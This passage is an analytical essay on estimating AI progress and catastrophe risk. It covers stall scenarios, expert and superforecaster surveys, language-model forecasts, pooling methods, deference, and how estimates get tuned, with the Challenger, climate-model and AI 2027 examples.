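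Developers might also run short of resources. Hobbs and colleagues report that the computing power used to train the leading models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. Its cost has risen 2.8-fold a year, and the electricity needed has risen 2.3-fold. Five more years at those rates would multiply the electricity by 64 and the cost by about 170, so a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $17 billion. Hobbs and colleagues cite estimates suggesting that developers can keep up the pace until about 2030, when electricity is likely to be the first resource to run short. They expect the supply of data to last that long too, partly because models can produce and check some of their own training material.

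A shortage of computing power would slow progress but not necessarily end it. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, equivalent to a 2.8-fold increase in computing power each year. If computing power stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at that rate, progress would continue at roughly 40% of its former speed, assuming that a tenfold increase from either source produces the same amount of progress. The real figure could be lower, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms.

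These causes are linked, so an analyst shouldn't estimate their probabilities separately and add them up. Investors pay for larger training runs because they expect better products. If the products disappoint, both the funding and the construction of new data centres may stop.

Governments and the public could also slow AI. Local opposition can delay data centres, as concerns about water did for one project in Chile. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. In June 2026, two days after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models that were already on the market.

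None of this is the same as an AI stall, because a company that can't release a model can still use it internally and train a better one. To cause a stall, a deliberate slowdown would have to limit development itself, probably in more than one country. Rapid progress may make such a slowdown more likely while making a technical stall less likely. It suggests that no technical barrier is near, but it also alarms people and gives governments more reason to step in.

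### Estimates of slow progress by 2030

Hobbs and colleagues describe four scenarios for 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They call all four plausible and decline to assign probabilities. Most of the experts they consulted expected an outcome between the scenarios where progress slows and where it continues. The scenarios are useful for testing a plan against different futures, but "plausible" could mean 5% or 50%.

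For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public how likely each of three levels of AI progress was to best describe the world in 2030. They ran the survey between October 2025 and February 2026. The average probability for the slowest level was 38.6% among economists, 45.0% among superforecasters and 40.8% among the public. AI experts disagreed widely, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 16.5% to 60%.

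These probabilities cover more than a stall. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of all freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, as cheaply and reliably as that person. It can also write literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and unload the dishwasher in some homes. Systems in late 2025 could not do all of that, so the scenario includes some progress. Respondents also had only three choices, so a person who expected a complete halt would have to pick the same one as a person who expected moderate disappointment. The 38.6% is best treated as an upper limit on the economists' probability of a stall by 2030.

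An earlier figure needs even more care. *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, gave slow progress a 28% chance, but the question had asked panellists what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. The average answer would be 28% if every panellist were certain that 28% would choose "slow", even though none of them expected most of the panel to choose it.

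### Evidence from 2026

The stall that Hobbs and colleagues describe has almost certainly not happened. In their scenario, AI systems in 2030 resemble those of 2025 and succeed half the time on coding tasks that take a person four hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR found in May 2026 that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about three hours. A model can usually succeed half the time on tasks several times longer than those on which it succeeds 80% of the time.

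The same result almost reached 3.4 hours, the median expert's forecast for the end of the year, with more than seven months left. By October, METR had also concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In the "Plateau" scenario of *Advanced AI*, by the European think tank CFG, a shortage of data holds back progress from 2026, and that has not happened on schedule either. Even the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, which found progress slower than its authors had once predicted, put it at 70–90% of the speed in AI 2027, their 2025 scenario of extremely fast progress.

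The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated progress on three well-known tests of AI. That is a reason to lower the 38.6% and the 45.0%, as long as the analyst would have raised them if the forecasts had overestimated progress.

Fast progress today is only moderate evidence about whether progress will stall by 2030. Aircraft were still getting faster in the 1950s, and extrapolating the trend would not have predicted the plateau that followed. The shortages of power and money that could stall AI progress are also more likely to come late in the decade. Suppose an analyst began 2026 with a 30% probability of a stall by 2030, and thinks the year's progress was three times as likely if no stall was coming. Bayes' rule lowers the estimate to 12.5%. If the progress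 was only 1.5 times as likely, the estimate falls to 22%.

A stall by 2030 might also be brief. AI research has been through several "winters", when funding and progress declined for years before recovering. If each five-year period from now on has a 10% chance of a stall, the chance of at least one over fifteen periods is 79%, but most of those stalls could end within a few years. An estimate therefore needs to specify a minimum length for the stall as well as a date.

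The difference can be large. Superforecasters gave slow progress by 2030 a 45% chance on average. In a spring 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel would agree by 2100 that AGI exists. The surveys had different participants and used different averages, but someone who held both views would have to give at least a 25% chance that AI progresses slowly until 2030 and still reaches AGI this century.

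### Why one number cannot replace the other

An AI stall would make stagnation more likely, but most economists don't think it would stop growth. Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that the median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey expected the US economy to grow by 2% a year around 2050 if AI progressed slowly. The forecast without any assumption about AI was 2.5%. Both forecasts are well above the 1% limit for stagnation, but they cover only the US and end fifty years before 2100.

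Rapid progress in AI doesn't rule out stagnation. If AI surpassed people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist expected US growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, but still gave a 10% chance to growth of 1% or less. Karger and colleagues report that economists pointed to slow adoption, an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Some also thought that very capable AI might lead to unrest or put many people out of work. Very capable AI might not transform the economy, so stagnation could still follow it even if transformative AI makes stagnation impossible, as the comparison of MacAskill and Lifland assumed.

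Suppose an analyst gives slow AI progress by 2030 a 40% chance, and thinks stagnation this century is 15% likely if that happens and 6% likely if it doesn't. The overall probability of stagnation is:

(0.4 × 0.15) + (0.6 × 0.06) = 0.096

If the analyst used the 40% chance of slow progress as the probability of stagnation, it would be about four times too high. Using the 9.6% chance of stagnation as the probability of slow progress would make the estimate of catastrophe too high. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on major risks, the median expert put the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If all progress that isn't slow is treated as rapid, a 40% chance of slow progress gives an overall risk of 6.8%, while a 9.6% chance gives 9.2%.

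## Using surveys, forecasters and language models

An analyst who has made a first estimate will usually want to compare it with other people's. Several groups have published very different probabilities that AI will cause a disaster.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed AI researchers in 2023. Superforecasters and AI experts gave estimates in the 2022 tournament on risks to humanity. Eleven members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record on short-range questions, also made estimates that year. The newest expert figures come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in May and June 2026.

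| Who | What they estimated | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", at any time | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | The same | Median 3% |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | AI takes over by 2100, if no other catastrophe comes first | 25% combined, members from 3% to 91.5% |
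| Expert panel, 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | Median 5% |

Samotsvety's figure is 66 times the superforecasters', partly because Samotsvety estimated the chance of an AI takeover, which need not kill anyone, while the superforecasters estimated the chance of extinction. The superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, more than five times their figure for extinction. But different definitions can't explain why the tournament's AI experts gave a figure eight times as high as the superforecasters' on the same question.

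Superforecasters do think some kinds of harm from AI are likely. On the 2026 panel, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave 62%. The large disagreements between the two groups are about the most extreme outcomes.

The panel is especially useful to an analyst who has already estimated how fast AI will progress, because the institute asked about slow and rapid progress separately. The median expert gave an AI catastrophe a 1% chance by 2050 if progress to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. An analyst who expects rapid progress should compare their estimate with the 5% figure, because the panel's overall figure of 2% by 2050 reflects the experts' uncertainty about the pace.

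### Who answers

AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 15% of them took part, according to its *FAQ* on the survey. Such a low response rate could bias the results if worried researchers are more likely to answer. To reduce this risk, AI Impacts paid respondents, sent many reminders and described the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress". It also checked the answers of people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median was also 5%.

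That is good evidence that the 5% did not come from committed campaigners. It is also a reason not to treat the figure as expert opinion in the usual sense, since many respondents had hardly considered the subject, and knowing how to train a model doesn't qualify them to predict how governments would respond to a dangerous one.

Many respondents were also much more worried than the median respondent. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

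AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but was still preparing the results when it wrote the *FAQ*. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Nobody can convert that share into a probability, because one person might support a slowdown at a 2% risk and another only at 30%.

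Recruitment probably affected the tournament as well. About 42% of its experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI as one of the world's most serious dangers, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. When Samotsvety combined only the estimates of the five members who had not been heavily involved in that movement before joining, it got 14% instead of 25%. Involvement might make people overestimate the risk, or people with good reasons to worry might get involved, and the figures fit both explanations.

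Some of the expert groups were also tiny. Hadshar reports that the five AI experts who answered in the tournament gave a median of 25% for world output passing the 115% mark by 2100. The 23 AI experts in the survey after the tournament gave 5%.

An extreme case of self-selection comes from a public talk at Harvard in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, given by one of its coauthors. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the audience a version of the AI Impacts question. The median answer was about 50% before the talk and about 70% after it, compared with 5% among AI researchers. People who attend a talk about a book with that title are likely to be worried already.

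The 20-point rise in the median also exaggerates how far people moved. Attendees chose between ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The average rose by 6 points, and 61% of people didn't change their answer.

### How the question is worded

AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to different versions of its extinction question. Those asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by "future AI advances" gave a median of 5%. Those asked only about cases caused by humans' inability to control AI gave a median of 10%, even though the second outcome is part of the first and so can't be more probable. Naming a specific cause probably brought more reasons for worry to mind, as Tversky and Koehler's theory would predict. A third group, asked the first question but only about the next hundred years, also gave a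 median of 5%.

A more open question can make the same profession seem almost unconcerned about existential risk. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which researchers wrote down what worried them most about AI, and only 3% named existential risk. This is consistent with the median of 5%, because someone who gives extinction a 5% chance might reasonably worry more about misinformation or job losses that seem almost certain.

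Wording had its largest effect when the tournament's organisers surveyed the public. One group gave the probability of human extinction as a percentage, and its median was 5%. Another group first read examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". Its median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

Neither figure looks like a considered belief. On a scale from 0 to 100, 5 seems small, though it means 1 in 20. The other figure, 1 in 15 million, is a fiftieth of the chance of being killed by lightning given in the second group's list of examples, yet it has to cover every way humanity could die out, including war, disease and AI. The second group saw both a new format and examples with very low probabilities, so we can't tell from the result which mattered more.

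AI researchers may be equally easy to sway, but AI Impacts doubts that those who answered 5% believe the risk is much smaller. A person who believes the risk is 0.0001% but feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, which are hard to see as clumsy attempts to express a tiny fraction. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave similar or slightly higher figures. These are good replies, and the last is the best, because people who think longer about a risk have more chances to notice if 5% is far too high.

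Earlier estimates can influence answers too. The tournament's background material on AI risk listed seven previous forecasts, four of which were exactly 5%. One critic suspects that this kept the experts' median close to 5%. The superforecasters had the same list and ended up at 0.38%, so the list can't have determined everyone's answer. Analysts can still guard against this influence by writing down their own estimate before looking at anyone else's.

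### Accuracy so far

Nobody can yet score forecasts for 2100, so on such questions the tournament rewarded participants for predicting other participants' answers. People who do this well also seem to be more accurate on short-range questions, but they can do it well just by being good at guessing the consensus. The superforecasters who were best at it gave human extinction caused by AI a probability of 0.088%.

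The tournament's near-term questions are a more direct test. On AI, both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off. Their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $65 million. OpenAI's GPT-4, released less than five months after the tournament closed, probably cost about $60 million to train. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of that happening by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%.

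By Bayes' rule, that one result favours the experts by a factor of 3.7, the ratio of the probabilities the two groups gave it. But the two groups were about equally accurate across all the near-term questions the institute scored, including those not about AI. The institute also found no clear link between how accurate people were and how much long-run risk they predicted.

Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review of 18 months of AI forecasts similarly found that superforecasters and the public made the largest errors, AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who had been more optimistic about AI than most, predicted a top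 score of 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

The missed forecasts are a good reason to trust superforecasters less than AI experts on how fast AI will progress. They are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because revenue, test scores and training costs all rose for much the same reason. Someone who assumed that AI would do very well would have beaten careful forecasters on nearly every question, but would do badly if progress slowed.

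The record is much less informative about catastrophe. A forecast of AI-caused extinction depends on both how capable AI will become and what capable AI will do, and the near-term questions test only judgements about the first. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, or 1% if AGI or transformative AI arrived by 2070. Correcting their mistake about the pace of AI might therefore raise their estimate about fourfold, still far below Samotsvety's 25% for an AI takeover.

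Samotsvety's members also had excellent short-range records. Three of them placed in the top four on a public forecasting site, ahead of every superforecaster there. A good record shows that a person weighs evidence sensibly, notices base rates and avoids wild overconfidence, which also helps with long-range questions. But when two groups with good records reach such different answers, an analyst can't use the records to decide which to believe and has to compare the groups' reasons.

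### Language models as forecasters

Language models can now forecast well enough to be another source of estimates. In July 2026, a model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasting. Two months later the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, for which it regularly asks four leading models for the probability of various disasters. The published figure is the median of their answers, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The table compares the first results with the medians of the institute's human experts from a few months earlier. Each catastrophe is defined as the death of at least about 10% of humanity.

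| | Four models, September 2026 | Human experts, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The models' figures for 2100 are about twice the experts'. They are much closer to the experts' figures for a future with rapid AI progress. The median expert's figures for that future were 10% for an AI catastrophe and 15% for a catastrophe from any cause. The models' figures may be higher because they are based on faster progress than the average expert expects.

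Language models can answer many questions without fatigue, so the institute can ask about many outcomes and dates, and repeat the questions whenever there is news. It can also ask how one forecast depends on another. When each model was told to assume that AI capabilities would rise faster over the next six months than it had forecast, its probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4.

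However, models that match superforecasters on a test of short-range questions aren't necessarily reliable about 2100, because the doubts about superforecasters' long-range estimates apply equally to the models. The median also comes from only four models, two made by OpenAI and two by Anthropic, and their estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question on extinction and disempowerment, five times each, in November 2026. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of the 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question gave answers between 0% and 70%.

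More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. More reasoning hardly changed a model's best estimate but raised the top of its plausible range. In 88% of answers, the most likely cause given was loss of control over AI.

### Why agreement can mean little

The models' near-agreement on about 10% is weaker evidence than the same agreement among 241 people who had studied the question separately, because the models learned from much of the same text, including published estimates of AI risk. One published estimate, Ord's in The Precipice, is also one in ten. Of the explanations the models gave, 18% referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers probably reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by the way developers train models to respond.

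A standard formula from statistics shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose each of n estimates is equally reliable, and the correlation between the errors of any two is ρ. The correlation is 0 if one estimate's error says nothing about another's, and 1 if they all make the same error. Averaging the estimates is then worth as much as averaging this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

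With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 241 ÷ 121, or about 2. With a correlation of 0.1, it is still fewer than 10. Adding more models barely helps, because the result can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation. Nobody knows the real correlation for questions like this, but 0.5 does not seem high for systems with such similar training.

Newer models' estimates are closer to one another than older models' are. The models could be converging on the truth because they understand their own abilities better, or they could share more training data. To distinguish between these explanations, Kauk suggests training models without the published estimates and checking whether they still produce an estimate of 10%. Until someone does this, an analyst who already knows the human estimates should treat the 241 answers as a summary of those estimates and hardly change their view.

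The same caution applies to people. Most of Samotsvety's members had read at least part of Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, and the group had discussed it section by section at weekly meetings. Some tournament participants reused his list of steps with their own probabilities. If his list leaves out an important way for things to go well or badly, many of these estimates are likely to be wrong in the same direction.

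### Combining several estimates

Pooling means combining several people's probabilities into one. Suppose five people give a catastrophe probabilities of 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60%. The mean is 17.6% and the median is 5%. The geometric mean of the odds is a third option. It requires turning each probability p into odds, p ÷ (1 − p), multiplying the five results, taking the fifth root and turning the answer back into a probability:

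(0.0101 × 0.0204 × 0.0526 × 0.25 × 1.5)^(1/5) = 0.0835

0.0835 ÷ 1.0835 = 0.077

So the same five answers give 17.6%, 5% or 7.7%, depending on the rule. The next table shows how the result under each rule changes when one person gives a more extreme answer.

| Rule | Original answers | If the 60% becomes 90% | If the 1% becomes 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 17.6% | 23.6% | 17.4% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
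| Geometric mean of odds | 7.7% | 10.7% | 2.1% |

The mean is right if one of the five has the correct account of the risk and each is equally likely to be that person. Taking the mean is then the same calculation as averaging over one's own uncertainty. Also, if each person's probabilities for a list of futures add up to 100%, the averages do too. But a single high answer can dominate the mean. The person who said 60% contributes 12 of the 17.6 percentage points, and may have misread the question.

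The median is a sensible choice for a large survey because a few careless answers at either end have little effect on it. But it doesn't reflect how far away the other answers are, even when the person who gave an outlying answer knows the most. Medians for a list of futures may also not add up to 100%. If three people divide their probability between three futures as 60/30/10, 10/60/30 and 30/10/60, the median for each future is 30%, and the total is 90%.

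The main argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it fits well with Bayes' rule. Suppose all five people see new evidence that each thinks is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. The geometric mean of odds gives the same answer whether the people update before the analyst pools their estimates or the analyst updates the pooled figure. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities gives 29% if the people update first and 39% if the analyst updates the pooled figure, unless the analyst also changes how much weight each person gets.

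The rule's weakness is its sensitivity to very small numbers. If one person moves from 1% to 0.001%, the result falls from 7.7% to 2.1%, though both of that person's answers mean "almost certainly not". If anyone says 0%, the pooled probability is 0% whatever the others think. Some of the AI researchers said 0%, so the rule would be useless for their survey without some adjustment. Samotsvety dropped its highest and lowest estimates before applying the rule. In the example, that would leave 2%, 5% and 20%, and give 6.1%.

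For a small group of careful people who disagree about how the world works, the mean is usually the best choice, because a planner needs to allow for the chance that the most worried person is right. For a survey of thousands, it makes sense to report both the median and the mean. The researchers' median of 5% and mean of 16.2% come from the same answers, and quoting only one gives a misleading impression of what AI researchers think.

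### Impressions and deference

An analyst can hold two probabilities for the same event without being inconsistent. One is her impression, based only on her own understanding of the evidence, and the other is a considered view that also takes account of what other people believe. Suppose her own reading of the arguments suggests a 30% risk from AI. She knows that many well-informed people give much lower figures, and she doubts that she has understood something they have all missed. She therefore settles on 12%, which is the figure she should use for betting and planning.

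But she should give the 30% if a colleague is collecting estimates to pool them. The 12% already includes the other people's opinions, so the colleague would count those opinions once through her and again through the people themselves.

Averaging published estimates can change the result a good deal if it counts one person's judgement more than once. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla study a risk separately and form impressions of 40%, 10% and 10%, which average 20%. If Ana publishes first, and Ben and Carla each move halfway towards her figure before publishing, they each publish 25% and the average rises to 30%.

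| | Impression | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | 40% |
| Ben | 10% | 25% |
| Carla | 10% | 25% |
| Average | 20% | 30% |

A reader who averages the published figures gets 30%. Ana's impression now makes up two-thirds of the average instead of one-third, because half of Ben's estimate and half of Carla's come from her. The mistake is to treat Ben's and Carla's published estimates as if they were impressions. Ben and Carla did nothing wrong, since moving towards a well-informed colleague is often sensible. The problem could get worse if Ana then read their figures, felt reassured that nobody was far below her, and became more confident in her 40%.

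Something similar happened in the 2022 tournament. In written arguments that Hadshar quotes, one forecasting team supported its dates for advanced AI by citing Cotra, Karnofsky, the forecasting website Metaculus and AI Impacts' survey of researchers. Karnofsky had based his figures partly on Cotra's report and on surveys of experts, so the team's list included some of the same opinions twice. Many Metaculus users had probably read Cotra too. The team reasonably thought it "may be wise to defer somewhat" to people who had studied the question at length, but an analyst who later averaged the tournament's results with Cotra's forecast would count her opinion again.

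Forecasters rarely say how much their published estimates rely on other people's opinions, so an analyst often has to guess from the sources they cite. When two estimates rest on the same report, it is safer to give the pair little more weight than one. Analysts can help their own readers by publishing both their own impression of the probability and their estimate after considering other people's views, and by naming the people whose opinions changed the figure.

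Some people respond to expert disagreement by adopting the experts' average instead of forming their own impressions. That can work well for one person, but it adds nothing to what the group knows. If every expert did this, the average would never change, however much the evidence did.

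## How estimates get tuned to a conclusion

An analyst may change an estimate because they learned something, or just because they disliked the conclusion it led to. An adjustment is ad hoc if its only justification is its effect on the conclusion. Estimates are tuned when they result from ad hoc adjustments, or from choices that all favor the same conclusion, whether or not the analyst intends it.

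### A test for ad hoc adjustments

A revision is legitimate, rather than ad hoc, if the reason for it would still count had it moved the answer the other way. Lifland lowered his estimate of AI risk from 40% to 35% because he had multiplied six numbers wrongly. He would have had the same reason to raise it if the correct product had been 45%. An analyst who discards a survey for having only 20 respondents, but keeps another of the same size that supports the conclusion, fails this test. Sample size is a good reason to doubt a survey, but it can't be why the analyst discarded one and kept the other.

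Doubting a result can be a legitimate reason to revise the inputs. Suppose an analyst multiplies the probabilities of the steps in an argument, gets a 60% risk of catastrophe, and thinks 60% can't be right. If there is independent evidence that the total is too high, such as a long record of similar alarms that came to nothing, some of the inputs should probably come down. The inputs should stay where they are if the analyst only fears that colleagues will laugh at 60%.

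The test can miss one kind of tuning. An analyst might recheck the spreadsheet only when the answer is unwelcome, and find a real mistake each time. Every correction passes the test, because a real mistake needs fixing whether the fix raises or lowers the estimate. But mistakes that produce welcome answers stay in, so the estimate drifts towards what the analyst wanted. The test therefore also applies to the decision to recheck.

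### Motivated reasoning

People judge evidence differently when they want a particular answer, even when they are trying to be accurate. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues had pairs of people read the file from a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. One played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and each predicted how much a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy. On average, the plaintiffs predicted about $18,500 more than the defendants. When people learned their role only after reading the file, the gap fell to about $7,000. Much of the bias seems to arise while people read and decide which facts matter, and they may not notice it when they choose a number.

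People also tend to stop looking sooner when they get the answer they want. The psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) had students test their saliva with a strip of paper, supposedly for an enzyme deficiency. The paper was ordinary and never changed colour. Students who believed an unchanged strip meant they were ill took longer to accept the result, and repeated the test more often, than students who believed it meant they were healthy.

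A well-known estimate can bias an analyst in the same way as a wish. In a 1974 talk, the physicist Richard Feynman described how Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge, which was slightly too low, affected later measurements. Later physicists' values crept upwards over the years instead of jumping straight to the right one. Feynman said this was because physicists who got a result far above Millikan's looked for a mistake until they found one, while those who got a result close to his didn't look so hard. An analyst who gets 0.5% for the risk from AI, and knows that Ord said one in ten, is in much the same position.

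Moving an estimate towards Ord's figure because he studied the question is deference, which can be sensible. Anchoring shifts an estimate towards a number even when that number carries no information. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people watch a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimate the percentage of United Nations countries that were African. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

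### Choosing the method after seeing the answer

In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn calculated how much harm a few flexible choices can do in an experiment. Psychologists usually accept a result if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. Simmons and his colleagues simulated thousands of experiments in which the treatment had no effect, and let an imaginary researcher make four ordinary choices after seeing the data:

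- which of two related outcomes to report;
- whether to add ten more participants to each group;
- whether to adjust for the participants' sex;
- which of three treatment groups to compare.

Each choice alone raised the false-positive rate from 5% to about 8–13%, and all four together raised it to 61%.

They also ran a real experiment, in which students listened to a song. After adjusting for the ages of the students' fathers, they found that students who had heard the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were almost a year and a half younger than those who had heard a different tune. A song can't change anyone's age, but the researchers had collected many other measurements, left out a third song, and checked the results repeatedly before deciding when to stop.

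A forecast for 2100 has no 5% threshold to pass, but it involves at least as many choices. Suppose three reasonable methods are each equally likely to give an answer above or below the truth, independently of one another. An analyst who wants a high figure tries them in turn and stops at the first that comes out high. The chance of finding one is:

1 − 0.5³ = 0.875

The analyst can then defend the chosen method honestly, because it is reasonable. Readers see only that method and its answer, and cannot know about the other two. The base rate for global catastrophe is easy to tune like this, because starting the record in 1200 gives 25% a century, while counting zero catastrophes over twenty centuries gives 4.5%.

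### The space shuttle

In January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000 (*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*). If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

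NASA had a reference class in solid-fuel rockets, for which a range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that great care might bring the figure below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials objected that those rockets carried no crew, and wrote that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". The presence of a crew is a fair reason to expect more careful work, but it isn't evidence that the work is a thousand times more reliable. The officials also cited the good history of crewed flights while declining to calculate a failure rate from history. They probably wouldn't have set the rocket record aside if it had shown one failure in a million.

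NASA officials treated warning signs in a similar way. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights, in one case to a third of the seal's radius. In an experiment, a seal had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman replied that the seals were not supposed to erode at all. If a crack runs a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. Officials counted each safe return as evidence of safety without counting the erosion on the same flights as evidence of danger.

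NASA changed the definition of failure for the space shuttle's main engines after seeing the test results. The original rule required sample engines to run without failure for twice as long as the time NASA wanted to certify, and US aviation authorities count a cracked turbine blade as a failure. When many blades cracked, NASA began to count only a complete fracture, and under that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman accepted that cracks might grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them, but nobody had proposed the new definition until engines failed under the old one.

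Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. The probability of at least one loss in 25 flights is 22% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, and 0.025% if it is 1 in 100,000, so a loss was about 900 times as likely under the engineers' figure. The engineers were probably too optimistic as well. A later NASA analysis, reported by collectSPACE, put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen. Those figures may be somewhat high, since they imply only a 7% chance that the first 24 flights would all return safely, as they did.

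Feynman could not tell whether the managers believed their number. They might have given it to reassure the government and keep their funding, or they might have been sincere and astonishingly out of touch with their engineers.

### Climate models

The economist Robert Pindyck argued in two papers, published in 2013 and 2017, that models of climate and the economy let the modeller obtain almost any result. Governments use these models to estimate how much harm each tonne of carbon dioxide does. Two of the inputs have a very large effect on the estimate, and there isn't enough evidence to settle the value of either.

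One input that can be tuned is the discount rate, which converts future damage into a value today. At 1.4% a year, $1 trillion of damage a century from now counts as about $250 billion today. At 5.5%, it counts as less than $5 billion. Economists have defended rates close to both.

The other is how quickly damage grows as the world warms. In William Nordhaus's widely used curve, 2.5°C of warming costs about 1.5% of output and 6°C costs 8%. Martin Weitzman proposed adding a term that raises the first figure only to 1.7% but the second to 50%. No modern economy has experienced 6°C of warming, so we can't tell from data which curve is better. A modeller who finds the results from Nordhaus's curve implausibly mild can switch to Weitzman's, and can cite a respected economist for either.

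Pindyck's criticism is somewhat more credible because he favoured a carbon tax and the models he attacked generally supported one. He was rejecting evidence for his own side, which people seldom do when they are tuning their estimates to a conclusion.

A defender of the models can reply that anyone with an opinion on climate policy needs a view about discounting and damage, and that a published model at least lets others see and change those assumptions. That is a good reason to build models, but the output isn't independent support for the opinion if the modeller chose the inputs with the output in mind. Pindyck's own suggestion, to rely more on experts' judgements about catastrophic outcomes, leaves just as much room for tuning.

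### AI 2027

The timeline model behind AI 2027, the scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others, provoked a similar dispute. The scenario's dates came before the model. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. The model, which the team published later, estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, partly by extrapolating METR's time horizons.

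In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long criticism of it. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, concentrated on a curve to which the forecasters gave about 40% weight. It began with a time horizon of 15 minutes, took 4.5 months for the first doubling, and assumed that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. Adding up all the doublings gives:

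4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length. The table shows how long it takes to reach tasks of about 250 hours, or six weeks of work, from the real starting point of 15 minutes and from an absurd one of 15 nanoseconds.

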